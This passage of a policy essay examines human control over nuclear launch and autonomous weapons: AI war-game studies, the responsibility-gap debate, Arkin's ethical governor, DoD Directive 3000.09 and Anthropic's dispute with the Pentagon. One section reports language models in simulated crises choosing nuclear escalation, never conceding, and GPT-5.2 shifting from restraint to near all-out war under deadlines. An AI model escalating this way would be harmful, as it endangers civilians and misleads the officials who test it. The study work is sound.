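Time may matter more than any of this wording. Petrov and the American officers could check the alarms because they had a few minutes to do so. In 1993 Blair recommended taking nuclear forces off alert and storing warheads apart from their missiles, which would give people hours or days to check. None of the promises made from 2022 to 2025 requires these steps.

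### Language models in simulated crises

If machines come to advise leaders, it matters what they would advise. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played each of the other two six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that it was unintended.

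At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom deterred opponents, who reduced their own level of force only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2's play changed most with the circumstances. It played with great restraint and lost all four games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when the scenario set one. On Payne's scale, where 450 is tactical nuclear use and 1,000 is all-out war, the median of its highest moves rose from 175 to 900. Payne writes in his main text that only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war and that simulated accidents twice raised GPT-5.2's moves to that level, but some of his footnotes describe those two moves as GPT-5.2's own choice.

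The game's rules partly explain this. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that never made concessions was playing sensibly under those rules. Wiener warned in 1960 about a machine that learns to win a war game on points, and the same caution applies to these results. No people played the game for comparison. Payne notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested.

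The change in GPT-5.2 under a time limit still matters because a real missile warning always comes with one. An official who had tested the model only in crises without a time limit would have called it cautious. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, so the result is relevant mainly to their use as advisers, which most of the promises allow.

### Performance, principle and the interests of rivals

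The false alarms support the claim that people judge attack warnings better than machines do, because machines reported attacks that were not happening and people caught the mistake. Better sensors and software would weaken that claim, but Moor's test of competence, a record of past decisions, cannot show when they are good enough. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another, so a warning system that always reported "no attack" would have been right every time so far, but its record would not show whether it could detect a real attack. Payne makes a related point about people, whose record of restraint covers only some eighty years and only the crises that happened to end without nuclear use.

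The wording of the promises also implies an in-principle claim. Britain and France refer to "sovereign decisions" and Congress to decisions "by the President", which reflects the argument from authority, that the power to start a nuclear war belongs to an office. The other grounds for reserving decisions to humans carry less weight here. Holding someone to account requires courts or voters, and few of either might survive a full nuclear exchange. The people of a destroyed city would also take little comfort from knowing that a person had chosen to destroy it.

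The promises don't state the reasons for them, which makes it easier for rivals to agree. A general who distrusts software and a head of state who wants to keep his own authority can accept the same wording. Leaders who make the promise give up no weapons, accept no inspections, and keep a power that few of them would want to give away. Each side also gains if the other avoids launching by mistake. Agreement on autonomous battlefield weapons is harder because an army may lose an engagement while it waits for human approval. This is one reason the CCW talks have moved so slowly.

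Governments also have some incentives to reduce human control. One that expects its leaders to die in the first minutes of a war may want a system like Perimeter. Payne also cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems were more credible because they left less room for people to change their minds. A state that wants its threats believed could therefore gain by reducing human control, or by letting others suspect that it has. Its rivals would have trouble finding out whether it had, since none of the promises gives anyone the right to inspect another country's launch software.

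## Machine killing and responsibility, 2004 to 2012

The nuclear promises concern one decision by one leader, whereas a weapon that finds its own targets on a battlefield might kill many people in an afternoon without anyone having chosen them. From 2004, philosophers, roboticists and campaigners argued about who would be responsible for those deaths and whether machines would kill the wrong people more or less often than soldiers do.

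### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias of the University of Kassel began the argument about blame, using examples such as lifts and toys. He started from the usual rule for machines. An operator who uses a device as the manual describes is responsible for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the device does not work as described. The owner of a candle is to blame if it sets fire to a house, but the maker is to blame if it explodes. Both parts of the rule depend on control, because a person is responsible only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives.

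Learning machines upset this arrangement because their rules change while they are in use. Matthias imagined a lift in an office tower that learns from the flow of passengers and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the lift had adjusted its own settings after installation. Even a proof that average waiting times will eventually fall to the minimum would not guarantee any particular passenger a short wait. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its makers cannot treat each one as a defect to remove. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine's action to take responsibility for it. He thought society could not do without such machines and wanted morality and law to adapt.

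The philosopher Robert Sparrow used the same problem to argue for keeping such machines out of war. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagined an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned but acts for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take resources or that the bombing will frighten onlookers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument, with Matthias's condition about control added, is as follows.

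1. An army may use a weapon only if, as a rule, someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. A person can fairly bear responsibility only for what she could control.
3. The programmers did not control the choice to bomb. If they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. A machine that learns can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
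4. The commander did not control the choice either, because his orders influenced the machine without settling what it would do.
5. The machine cannot bear responsibility, because that requires that people could punish it, and punishment requires real suffering.
6. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow gives several reasons for the first premise. Accepting responsibility for a death is the least that an army owes its enemy, and an army that fails to do so treats enemy soldiers "like vermin". Relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why the person died. Courts cannot prosecute war crimes if nobody is responsible for them, and Sparrow expects wars to become much worse as a result. Only this last reason would be weaker if the machines committed very few crimes.

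The fifth premise needs more defence, because an army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it. Sparrow replies that this would be punishment only if people could feel they had seriously wronged a robot that turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer avoid the loss of soldiers. His gap therefore covers machines that are more than simple tools but less than full persons. He compares them to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders do not control but are too young to answer for them.

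The obvious remedy is to have a human approve every shot, and the manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme assured Sparrow that this would happen. Sparrow thought it would work for a time, but he expected armies to drop it because air combat was becoming too fast for human reactions and enemies would jam the radio links. Once one country dropped it, the others would have a strong reason to follow. He also pointed out that a pilot may fire at an icon because software has marked it as hostile. Davidovic's commander, who receives only an agent's summary of the camera feeds, is in much the same position.

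### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought that the critics were comparing robots with an ideal soldier. He made his case in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, and in an article drawn from it, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. In the article, he accepts that no robot will behave perfectly in battle but is convinced that robots can behave better than people.

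Arkin argues that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. It can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. His example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He adds that a robot working alongside soldiers could report any crimes it recorded, and that its presence might deter such crimes.

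His main evidence about soldiers was an anonymous 2006 survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq by the US Army surgeon general's office. About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants, and 17 per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture, whether to save a comrade or to get information about insurgents. The two services differed noticeably on some questions.

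| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants as those with low levels. This finding is the strongest support for Arkin's argument, since a robot would not feel anger.

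The survey provides much less evidence about unlawful killing. It defined mistreatment as stealing from noncombatants, damaging their property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking them, according to Sara Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. The army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that the troops had not acted on their thoughts. That may be true of torture, but a tenth of them reported mistreating a noncombatant. The survey gives good reason to doubt that soldiers reliably meet the standard critics demand of machines, but it did not test robots, so it cannot show that they would meet it.

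Arkin also cites an interview study from the Second World War in which only 15 per cent of the men had fired at the enemy during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have since disputed the figure. Arkin takes it as evidence that people are hard to turn into fighters, but it may equally show that many people resist killing even under orders. Replacing soldiers with robots would remove that reluctance as well as the anger.

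### How the ethical governor works

Arkin and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor" to make a robot obey the law. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out, and it can only change or block a proposal. In a prototype for a simulated drone, it worked in these steps.

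1. It converted sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". Other software had already classified each possible target, for example as a combatant, and given a degree of certainty. The certainty had to exceed a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. It checked these statements against a list of prohibitions. Some came from the law of war, and changing them required special two-key permission. Others came from the rules for that mission. Breaking any one of them blocked the attack.
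3. It checked whether an instruction required the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, it did not allow the drone to fire.
4. It searched for a weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm. It began with the most effective weapon and estimated the casualties and damage from each position.
5. It compared the expected harm with a table that ranked the military importance of targets from 1 to 5. A target ranked 1 justified no collateral damage, 2 a low level, 3 or 4 a medium level, and 5 a high level. If the harm was too great, the governor tried a less powerful weapon, and if none was acceptable, it blocked the attack.
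6. After blocking an attack, it reported the rule responsible, so that the operator or the planning software could try something else.

In one test, the simulated drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The team had set the control software to propose attacking every enemy target, but the governor blocked this attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy was surrounded by a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

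These tests show that a program can apply rules to facts it is given. The simulation supplied the facts that the people at the funeral were enemy soldiers and the large building was a hospital, so the tests do not show that a program can find such facts itself. Arkin listed telling combatants from noncombatants and clearly assigning responsibility among the "daunting problems" that remained.

The values in the table were also hypothetical. In a real system, someone would have to decide how many taxi passengers' lives a convoy is worth, and that decision would apply to every convoy the drone met. Moor's exception for priorities among basic values raised the same difficulty in sentencing. Arkin could reply that commanders already make such trade-offs, often in a hurry and without writing them down, and that with a table, lawyers can at least inspect them before anyone dies. That is an advantage,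 but a table with five ranks leaves out most of what a good commander would consider, such as whether the convoy will be clear of the taxi in ten minutes.

The US Army had funded the governor, but Arkin did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use it. He told the journalist Paul Hyman that researchers get "little or no feedback" after handing in such a project.

### Sharkey's objection, then and now

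Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, said machines could not do what the governor required. A robot's sensors might detect a warm, human-shaped object, but its software could not tell whether that person was a civilian. The law makes this harder by defining civilians as people who are not combatants, which gives programmers no feature for the software to detect.

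Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem, choosing the weapon and aim that do the least damage, and a hard one, deciding whether the target is worth any civilian deaths at all. A computer can solve the easy problem, but nobody has an agreed measure for the hard one. Arkin's governor searches for the least damaging option, and for the hard problem it looks up a number that a person chose. In an article for the group Scientists for Global Responsibility, Sharkey warned that people were about to hand decisions over human deaths to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid".

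That remark is a claim about what software can do, and it no longer describes the best software. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that deep-learning models can recognise soldiers, weapons and tanks in live sensor feeds. Current models can also describe a scene in ordinary language. If shown a man with a rifle in a field of sheep, a model may suggest that he is a herdsman, which no program could do when Sharkey began writing.

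Recognising a rifle still does not settle whether its owner is a lawful target. The herdsman may be a lookout, and whether he is taking a direct part in the fighting depends on what he has been doing and what he intends to do next. To compare machines with soldiers, researchers would have to test both on the same ambiguous scenes, with smoke, damaged cameras and enemies trying to deceive them. No such comparison appears to be public, and Wood and colleagues note that armies keep many details of their systems secret. Sharkey's "cannot" is therefore too strong as a general claim about distinction today, but an army that wants to use such a weapon among civilians still has to show that the weapon can tell them from fighters.

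Proportionality is different. A language model can now write a fluent comparison of a radar's military value with four likely deaths next door, but nobody could score its answer, even if the model were much better. Nobody can score a human commander's answer either, so the lack of a measure does not show that machines do worse. Anyone who would still refuse to let the machine decide needs a reason other than performance, such as who has the authority to decide or what the victims are owed.

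### *Losing Humanity* and the call for a ban

Campaigners turned these arguments into demands on governments. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scientists and philosophers, proposed a norm against autonomous weapons in 2010, and the organisation Article 36 called for a ban in April 2012, according to the politics blog Duck of Minerva. On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch, a much larger organisation, published *Losing Humanity* jointly with a clinic at Harvard Law School. The report called for a treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which set a standard of human judgment instead of a ban.

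Human Rights Watch said that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist but that some experts expected them within 20 to 30 years. It also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if the person on the loop had too little oversight to matter, so giving an operator half a second to stop a missile would not have made the weapon acceptable.

The organisation's main legal argument was that robots would be incapable of following the rules on distinction and proportionality. To tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, a soldier has to understand intentions, which the report said a robot could not do. This argument turns Sharkey's performance claim into a forecast about machines that nobody had built. In a later report, the organisation separates the limits of current technology from limits that, in its view, suggest machines will never match people at some tasks. One of its examples is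 talking to a person to defuse a confrontation. Programs now converse well, so this example needs a further argument, perhaps that a frightened man would not trust the voice of a machine that is aiming at him.

*Losing Humanity* also argued that a soldier who identifies with another person will be more reluctant to harm him. Arkin had counted robots' lack of emotion as an advantage. Anger makes some soldiers cruel and pity makes others hold their fire, and neither side had evidence about which effect is larger. If machines turned out to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, the argument about soldiers' reluctance would no longer be a reason to expect more deaths from using machines.

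Two other arguments in the report do not depend on how accurately robots shoot. Soldiers may refuse a dictator's order to fire on their own people, but robots would obey. Arkin's governor would offer little protection, because the dictator's engineers could rewrite its prohibitions. The report also warned that leaders might go to war more readily if their own troops were safe. More capable robots would make both dangers worse. But the second danger also applies to remotely piloted drones, whose operators choose every target, so it is a reason to worry about remote warfare more than a reason to reserve targeting decisions for people.

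If Arkin's forecast is right and robots could one day spare civilians whom soldiers would have killed, a ban would lead to those civilians' deaths. A ban would lose nothing worth having if robots can never follow the law. Human Rights Watch wanted states to act before the weapons appeared in national arsenals, and so before anyone could know whether he was right. Acting that early is reasonable if armies rarely give up a weapon once they have it, so the case for a ban depends as much on a judgement about politics as on one about robots.

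*Out of the loop*, written by military lawyers, answered the report. One difficulty for a complete ban is that a weapon attacking warships far out at sea needs little skill at recognising civilians. The performance argument therefore supports limits on where armed forces use autonomous weapons more directly than it supports a complete ban.

### Who could answer for the deaths

Human Rights Watch had also taken up Sparrow's argument, adding that if nobody could be punished, the law would fail to deter crimes or give victims justice. In 2015 the organization and the Harvard clinic published a second report, *Mind the Gap*, on the subject. Bonnie Docherty, who wrote it, concluded that the lack of accountability strengthened the case for a ban (Common Dreams, 2015).

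Critics deny that the gap exists, or say that armies and courts can close it. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent assumption and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Sparrow's best argument that a machine could decide without being to blame is his comparison with child soldiers, since a ten-year-old with a rifle does decide and is not to blame. But the example also helps his critics. Recruiting a child under fifteen is itself a war crime, so the recruiter can be punished. Sparrow would have to say that this punishes the recruiter for putting the child there, and leaves nobody responsible for the particular people the child shot.

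In a more practical reply from 2026, Wood and colleagues argue that objections to one kind of military AI often do not apply to another, and that critics should say which system they mean. The distinction matters for Sparrow's argument, since he himself compares existing autonomous weapons to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot is responsible for a stray shell. A weapon that attacks anything with a certain radar signature fits this comparison. The officer who switches it on knows what kind of thing it will attack, so he can fairly be held responsible for its strikes. Davidovic's language-model agent, which weighs evidence in ways that nobody wrote down, is closer to the machine Sparrow had in mind. The responsibility gap, if there is one, is therefore a problem for only some autonomous weapons.

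Even with Sparrow's kind of machine, an officer can be to blame for deploying it. If he sends a weapon he knows to be unreliable into a crowded town, he is reckless even though he cannot predict which family it will hit, just as a drunk driver is reckless even though he does not choose his victim. But this reply does not cover an officer who tests the weapon thoroughly, uses it only where it has worked before, and still learns that it has bombed prisoners.

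Sparrow concedes that war includes accidents for which nobody can fairly be blamed, and he objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. If a careful officer's weapon bombs prisoners once in ten thousand missions, the bombing looks like one of the accidents Sparrow accepts. He can reply that the machine in his example bombed the prisoners deliberately, however rare such bombings may be. But that reply works only if the machine acted for reasons of its own, which a faulty missile does not do, and Sparrow chooses not to settle what such autonomy consists of.

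Command responsibility, a doctrine of international criminal law, already makes officers liable for some acts they did not choose. A commander can be guilty if he knew, or should have known, that his subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits machines badly because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. This may matter little after the first incident, because a commander who learns that his drones fire on surrendering troops and sends them out again can himself be guilty of ordering an unlawful attack. But if he had no warning before the first incident, a court could convict nobody for it under the doctrine.

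A state, by contrast, is responsible for what its armed forces do and can owe compensation even if no individual is guilty. After the *Vincennes* killed 290 people, the US Navy court-martialled nobody, and the United States later paid the victims' families without admitting legal liability. A state could do the same after a robot's mistake. Sparrow thinks victims' families are owed a responsible person and that person's reasons, which compensation does not provide, although some families might want money and an official acknowledgement above all.

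Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible. They propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. This removes much of the unfairness to the officer, who has volunteered. It does less for the relatives of someone the machines kill, because a general who signed for a thousand drones has no reasons of her own for that death. The proposal could still make her more careful about which drones she signs for, provided that the penalty is real and she is free to refuse.

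Human forces also cause deaths for which nobody answers, as in the *Vincennes* case, and many of the troops in Arkin's survey would not commit to reporting a comrade who killed an innocent person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that blame is already hard to assign wherever people and machines share a complex task. Sparrow requires only that someone *can* be held responsible, so he can say that justice is still possible when a platoon stays silent about a killing, but not when a robot kills. The distinction is sound, but the victim's family may see no difference. A robot's records might even make it easier to find out who set its thresholds and who approved its use, if the army keeps them and lets an outside investigator read them.

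The responsibility gap is largely an objection in principle, because even if a machine becomes more accurate, nobody answers for the deaths it still causes. Armies can narrow the gap by naming a responsible officer before each deployment and by refusing to use weapons whose choices that officer cannot reasonably foresee. These rules would still permit many of the weapons that *Losing Humanity* proposed banning.

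## The United States standard of human judgment, 2012 to 2026

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 sets rules for designing, testing, approving and using autonomous weapons, but does not ban them. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that US delegates have also defended in Geneva. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to hold the department to a stricter limit, and the dispute went to two courts.

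### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets by itself once activated, even if an operator can watch and override it.

A semi-autonomous weapon is one meant to attack only targets an operator has selected. Its software may find and identify possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the missile, as long as the operator decides what to attack. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too broad.

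This definition depends on how the military means to use a weapon. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch and might hit whatever their sensors find first. The directive calls them semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in view. The GGE's chair, by contrast, looked only at what a system can do. The directive also leaves out mines.

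The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. An autonomous weapon by definition attacks without further approval, and the directive explains how officials can get such a weapon approved. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, adds that human judgment here means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually.

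Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for forty minutes and attack the rocket launchers it finds. She exercises judgment when she picks the valley, the hour and the type of target. If the drone finds a launcher beside a clinic in the thirtieth minute, nobody judges whether to fire at that launcher, yet the mission may still satisfy the directive.

This flexibility makes sense because a ship's crew facing ten missiles may have only seconds, and a rule requiring approval for each shot could get them killed. But a standard that fits every case is also hard to violate. The clearest minimum is that whoever authorises, directs or operates the weapon must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. Beyond that, the directive mostly sets a testing standard, which is the policy that suits a performance claim, and lets machines do more as they prove reliable.

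### Two weapons in the review

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they are fielded, or put into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

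Suppose the Navy wants a new gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it. The gun is autonomous because it picks its own targets, but it does not need the senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that attack objects to defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers. Officials must record why the exemption applies, and the gun still goes through testing, a legal review and the usual purchasing approvals. If a commander later wanted to mount it at a checkpoint and let it fire at people, the exemption would no longer apply and the commander would need senior approval.

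Suppose the Army wants a drone that flies behind enemy lines, keeps radio silence, searches a marked area for one model of rocket launcher and destroys any it finds. The drone is autonomous because a model is not a specific group of targets, and no exemption covers this kind of attack. The drone would go through these steps.

1. Before development, the three officials check that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate judgment when they plan and use the drone. It must keep to the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise break off the attack or ask an operator. A drone that keeps radio silence cannot ask, so it has to break off.
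2. They also check that the targeting method takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, that the Army has a realistic test plan, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.
3. The Army builds the drone and tests it against an enemy who adapts, for example with decoys or jamming.
4. Before fielding, the officials check the test results, the training and the controls. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the drone quickly if it misbehaves, someone must be monitoring for changes that could make it fail, and lawyers must have completed their review.
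5. If the Army later wants to use the drone in a city, or to add supply trucks to its targets, it needs a new review unless the earlier approval already covers the change.

The officials must be satisfied that the design minimises failures. Under the directive, this means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The directive gives no figure, so someone has to decide how many mistaken strikes are acceptable for each weapon, much as someone had to fill in the table in Arkin's governor.

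The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define that phrase, and a general could plausibly apply it to most of a war. The rules on testing, legal review and human judgment still apply after a waiver, but there may be nobody outside the weapon's own programme checking that it follows them.

It is hard to tell how often officials have used the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a defence official said he could not comment on individual systems. Perhaps no weapon had needed the review, or perhaps the department had kept the reviews secret.

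### What changed in 2023

The 2023 revision was the first major update since 2012, as Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, notes. It lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023), and added a flowchart and a set of ethical principles for AI. Two of these principles require that department personnel remain responsible for the AI they use and be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. The revision also created a working group to support the senior reviewers.

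The 2012 exemption from senior review covered weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases. The 2023 text narrowed the review by also exempting weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. An automatic gun defending a robot boat, for example, no longer needs senior review if an operator supervises it and it fires only at objects.

The department's news service reported that the core of the directive had not changed, and gave advances in technology and changes in the department as reasons for the update (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Human Rights Watch agreed that the change was not radical, and called the new text inadequate for that reason.

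A testing standard also needs people to carry out the tests and monitoring. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on ten of the more than 300 military AI projects then under way. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says officials on four of the projects said their requirements did not match the department's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

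The audit does not show that anyone broke the directive. The guidelines are separate from the directive, not all ten projects were weapons, some were at an early stage, and most teams had at least begun to follow the guidelines. But the directive relies on the same kind of work as the guidelines, and it is worrying that some officials could not say whether that work would be done.

### An older rule about contractors

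American law had long required that federal employees, not contractors, make some government decisions. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 calls a function "inherently governmental" if it is so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. Such functions include using discretion in applying government authority and making value judgments in decisions for the government. Procurement rules list commanding troops and controlling prosecutions as examples. Contractors may still collect information and give advice.

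Skill makes no difference under this rule. A retired general who works for a contractor may be a better tactician than the colonel he advises, but the colonel has to give the orders. The rule is an in-principle claim based on authority, whereas Directive 3000.09 deals mainly with whether a weapon works as its commander intends.

The contractor rule does not settle what machines may do, because a drone that the Army owns and operates is not a contractor, but the rule is useful for thinking about decision-support systems. In 2011 the White House's procurement office warned agencies that a contractor's work could be so extensive, or so close to a finished decision, that the official had little left to decide. Davidovic's commander has the same problem with his software agent. Directive 3000.09 probably would not help him, because it applies only to weapon systems, and a separate program that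 assesses targets may not count as a weapon system.

### Congress, the White House and the next version

The directive is department policy, so a secretary of defense can change it without a vote in Congress. Congress has not written its standard of human judgment into law, but has required the department to report on the directive. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and to explain it. The act for fiscal 2025 requires a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of waivers.

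On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The memorandum calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and says commanders remain accountable. It does not specify whether the department should keep the phrase about human judgment. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could lead to a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for a more modest update to the definitions, because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

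The deadline passed on 3 September. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the latest public one.

A revision of the military's targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 without public disclosure, suggests that policy is moving toward greater autonomy. It describes current practice as having a human in the loop but expects "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and it says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing the present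 and the doctrine's predictions concern the future. But the practice the official described exceeds what the directive requires, so the department could change it without violating the directive.

Congress was also considering how to organise these forces. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests. In early October it was unclear whether the final act would include the section, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had by then announced a similar Autonomous Warfare Command. Under a memo of 30 November, the command would begin operating on 1 October 2027, and Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress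 did not act (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). These plans cover who buys and commands the machines, but not what a person must decide before a machine fires.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of large language models, was the first developer of models this advanced to put them on the government's classified networks. Its later court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, says the Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 the department insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

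In a public statement in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different kinds of reasons for the two limits. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the best current AI systems were not reliable enough to run them and the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to improve reliability. These reasons concern performance, so by this reasoning the weapons limit should end once the systems and safeguards are good enough. He objected to mass domestic surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, and more accurate software would not meet that objection.

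The weapons limit was also narrow. It allowed the military to use Claude to analyse intelligence or help people choose targets. Amodei later said that any use of Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Iran would not have crossed the company's limits.

Anthropic and the department disagreed less about letting machines kill than their public quarrel suggested, because the directive also allows autonomous weapons only after testing. They disagreed largely about who decides when the technology is ready, and whether a company may keep its product out of such weapons until the company agrees it is ready.

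### The government's measures and OpenAI's agreement

On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give up the two limits, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that he called Claude a "significant supply chain risk" and found that no milder measure was reasonably available. The department's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

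OpenAI, a rival developer, reached its own agreement within hours of the February announcement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and the principle of human responsibility for the use of force. The contract language OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes. Under its terms, which cited the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the company's models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control.

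That clause gives less protection than it seems to, because the directive does not require a person to control or approve each attack. Requiring human responsibility is also weaker than requiring human choice, since an army can hold an officer responsible for a strike he did not choose. OpenAI also pointed to the practical safeguard that its models would run only in the cloud, and not on devices such as drones, where a weapon might need them to work without a connection. This would make some autonomous weapons harder to build with its models, but a drone with a radio link could still take instructions from a model in the cloud.

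The White House made its position general policy in June with NSPM-11. The memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though waivers of up to a year are available. EPIC, a civil-liberties group, said in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum paid only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

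### Two courts, two statutes

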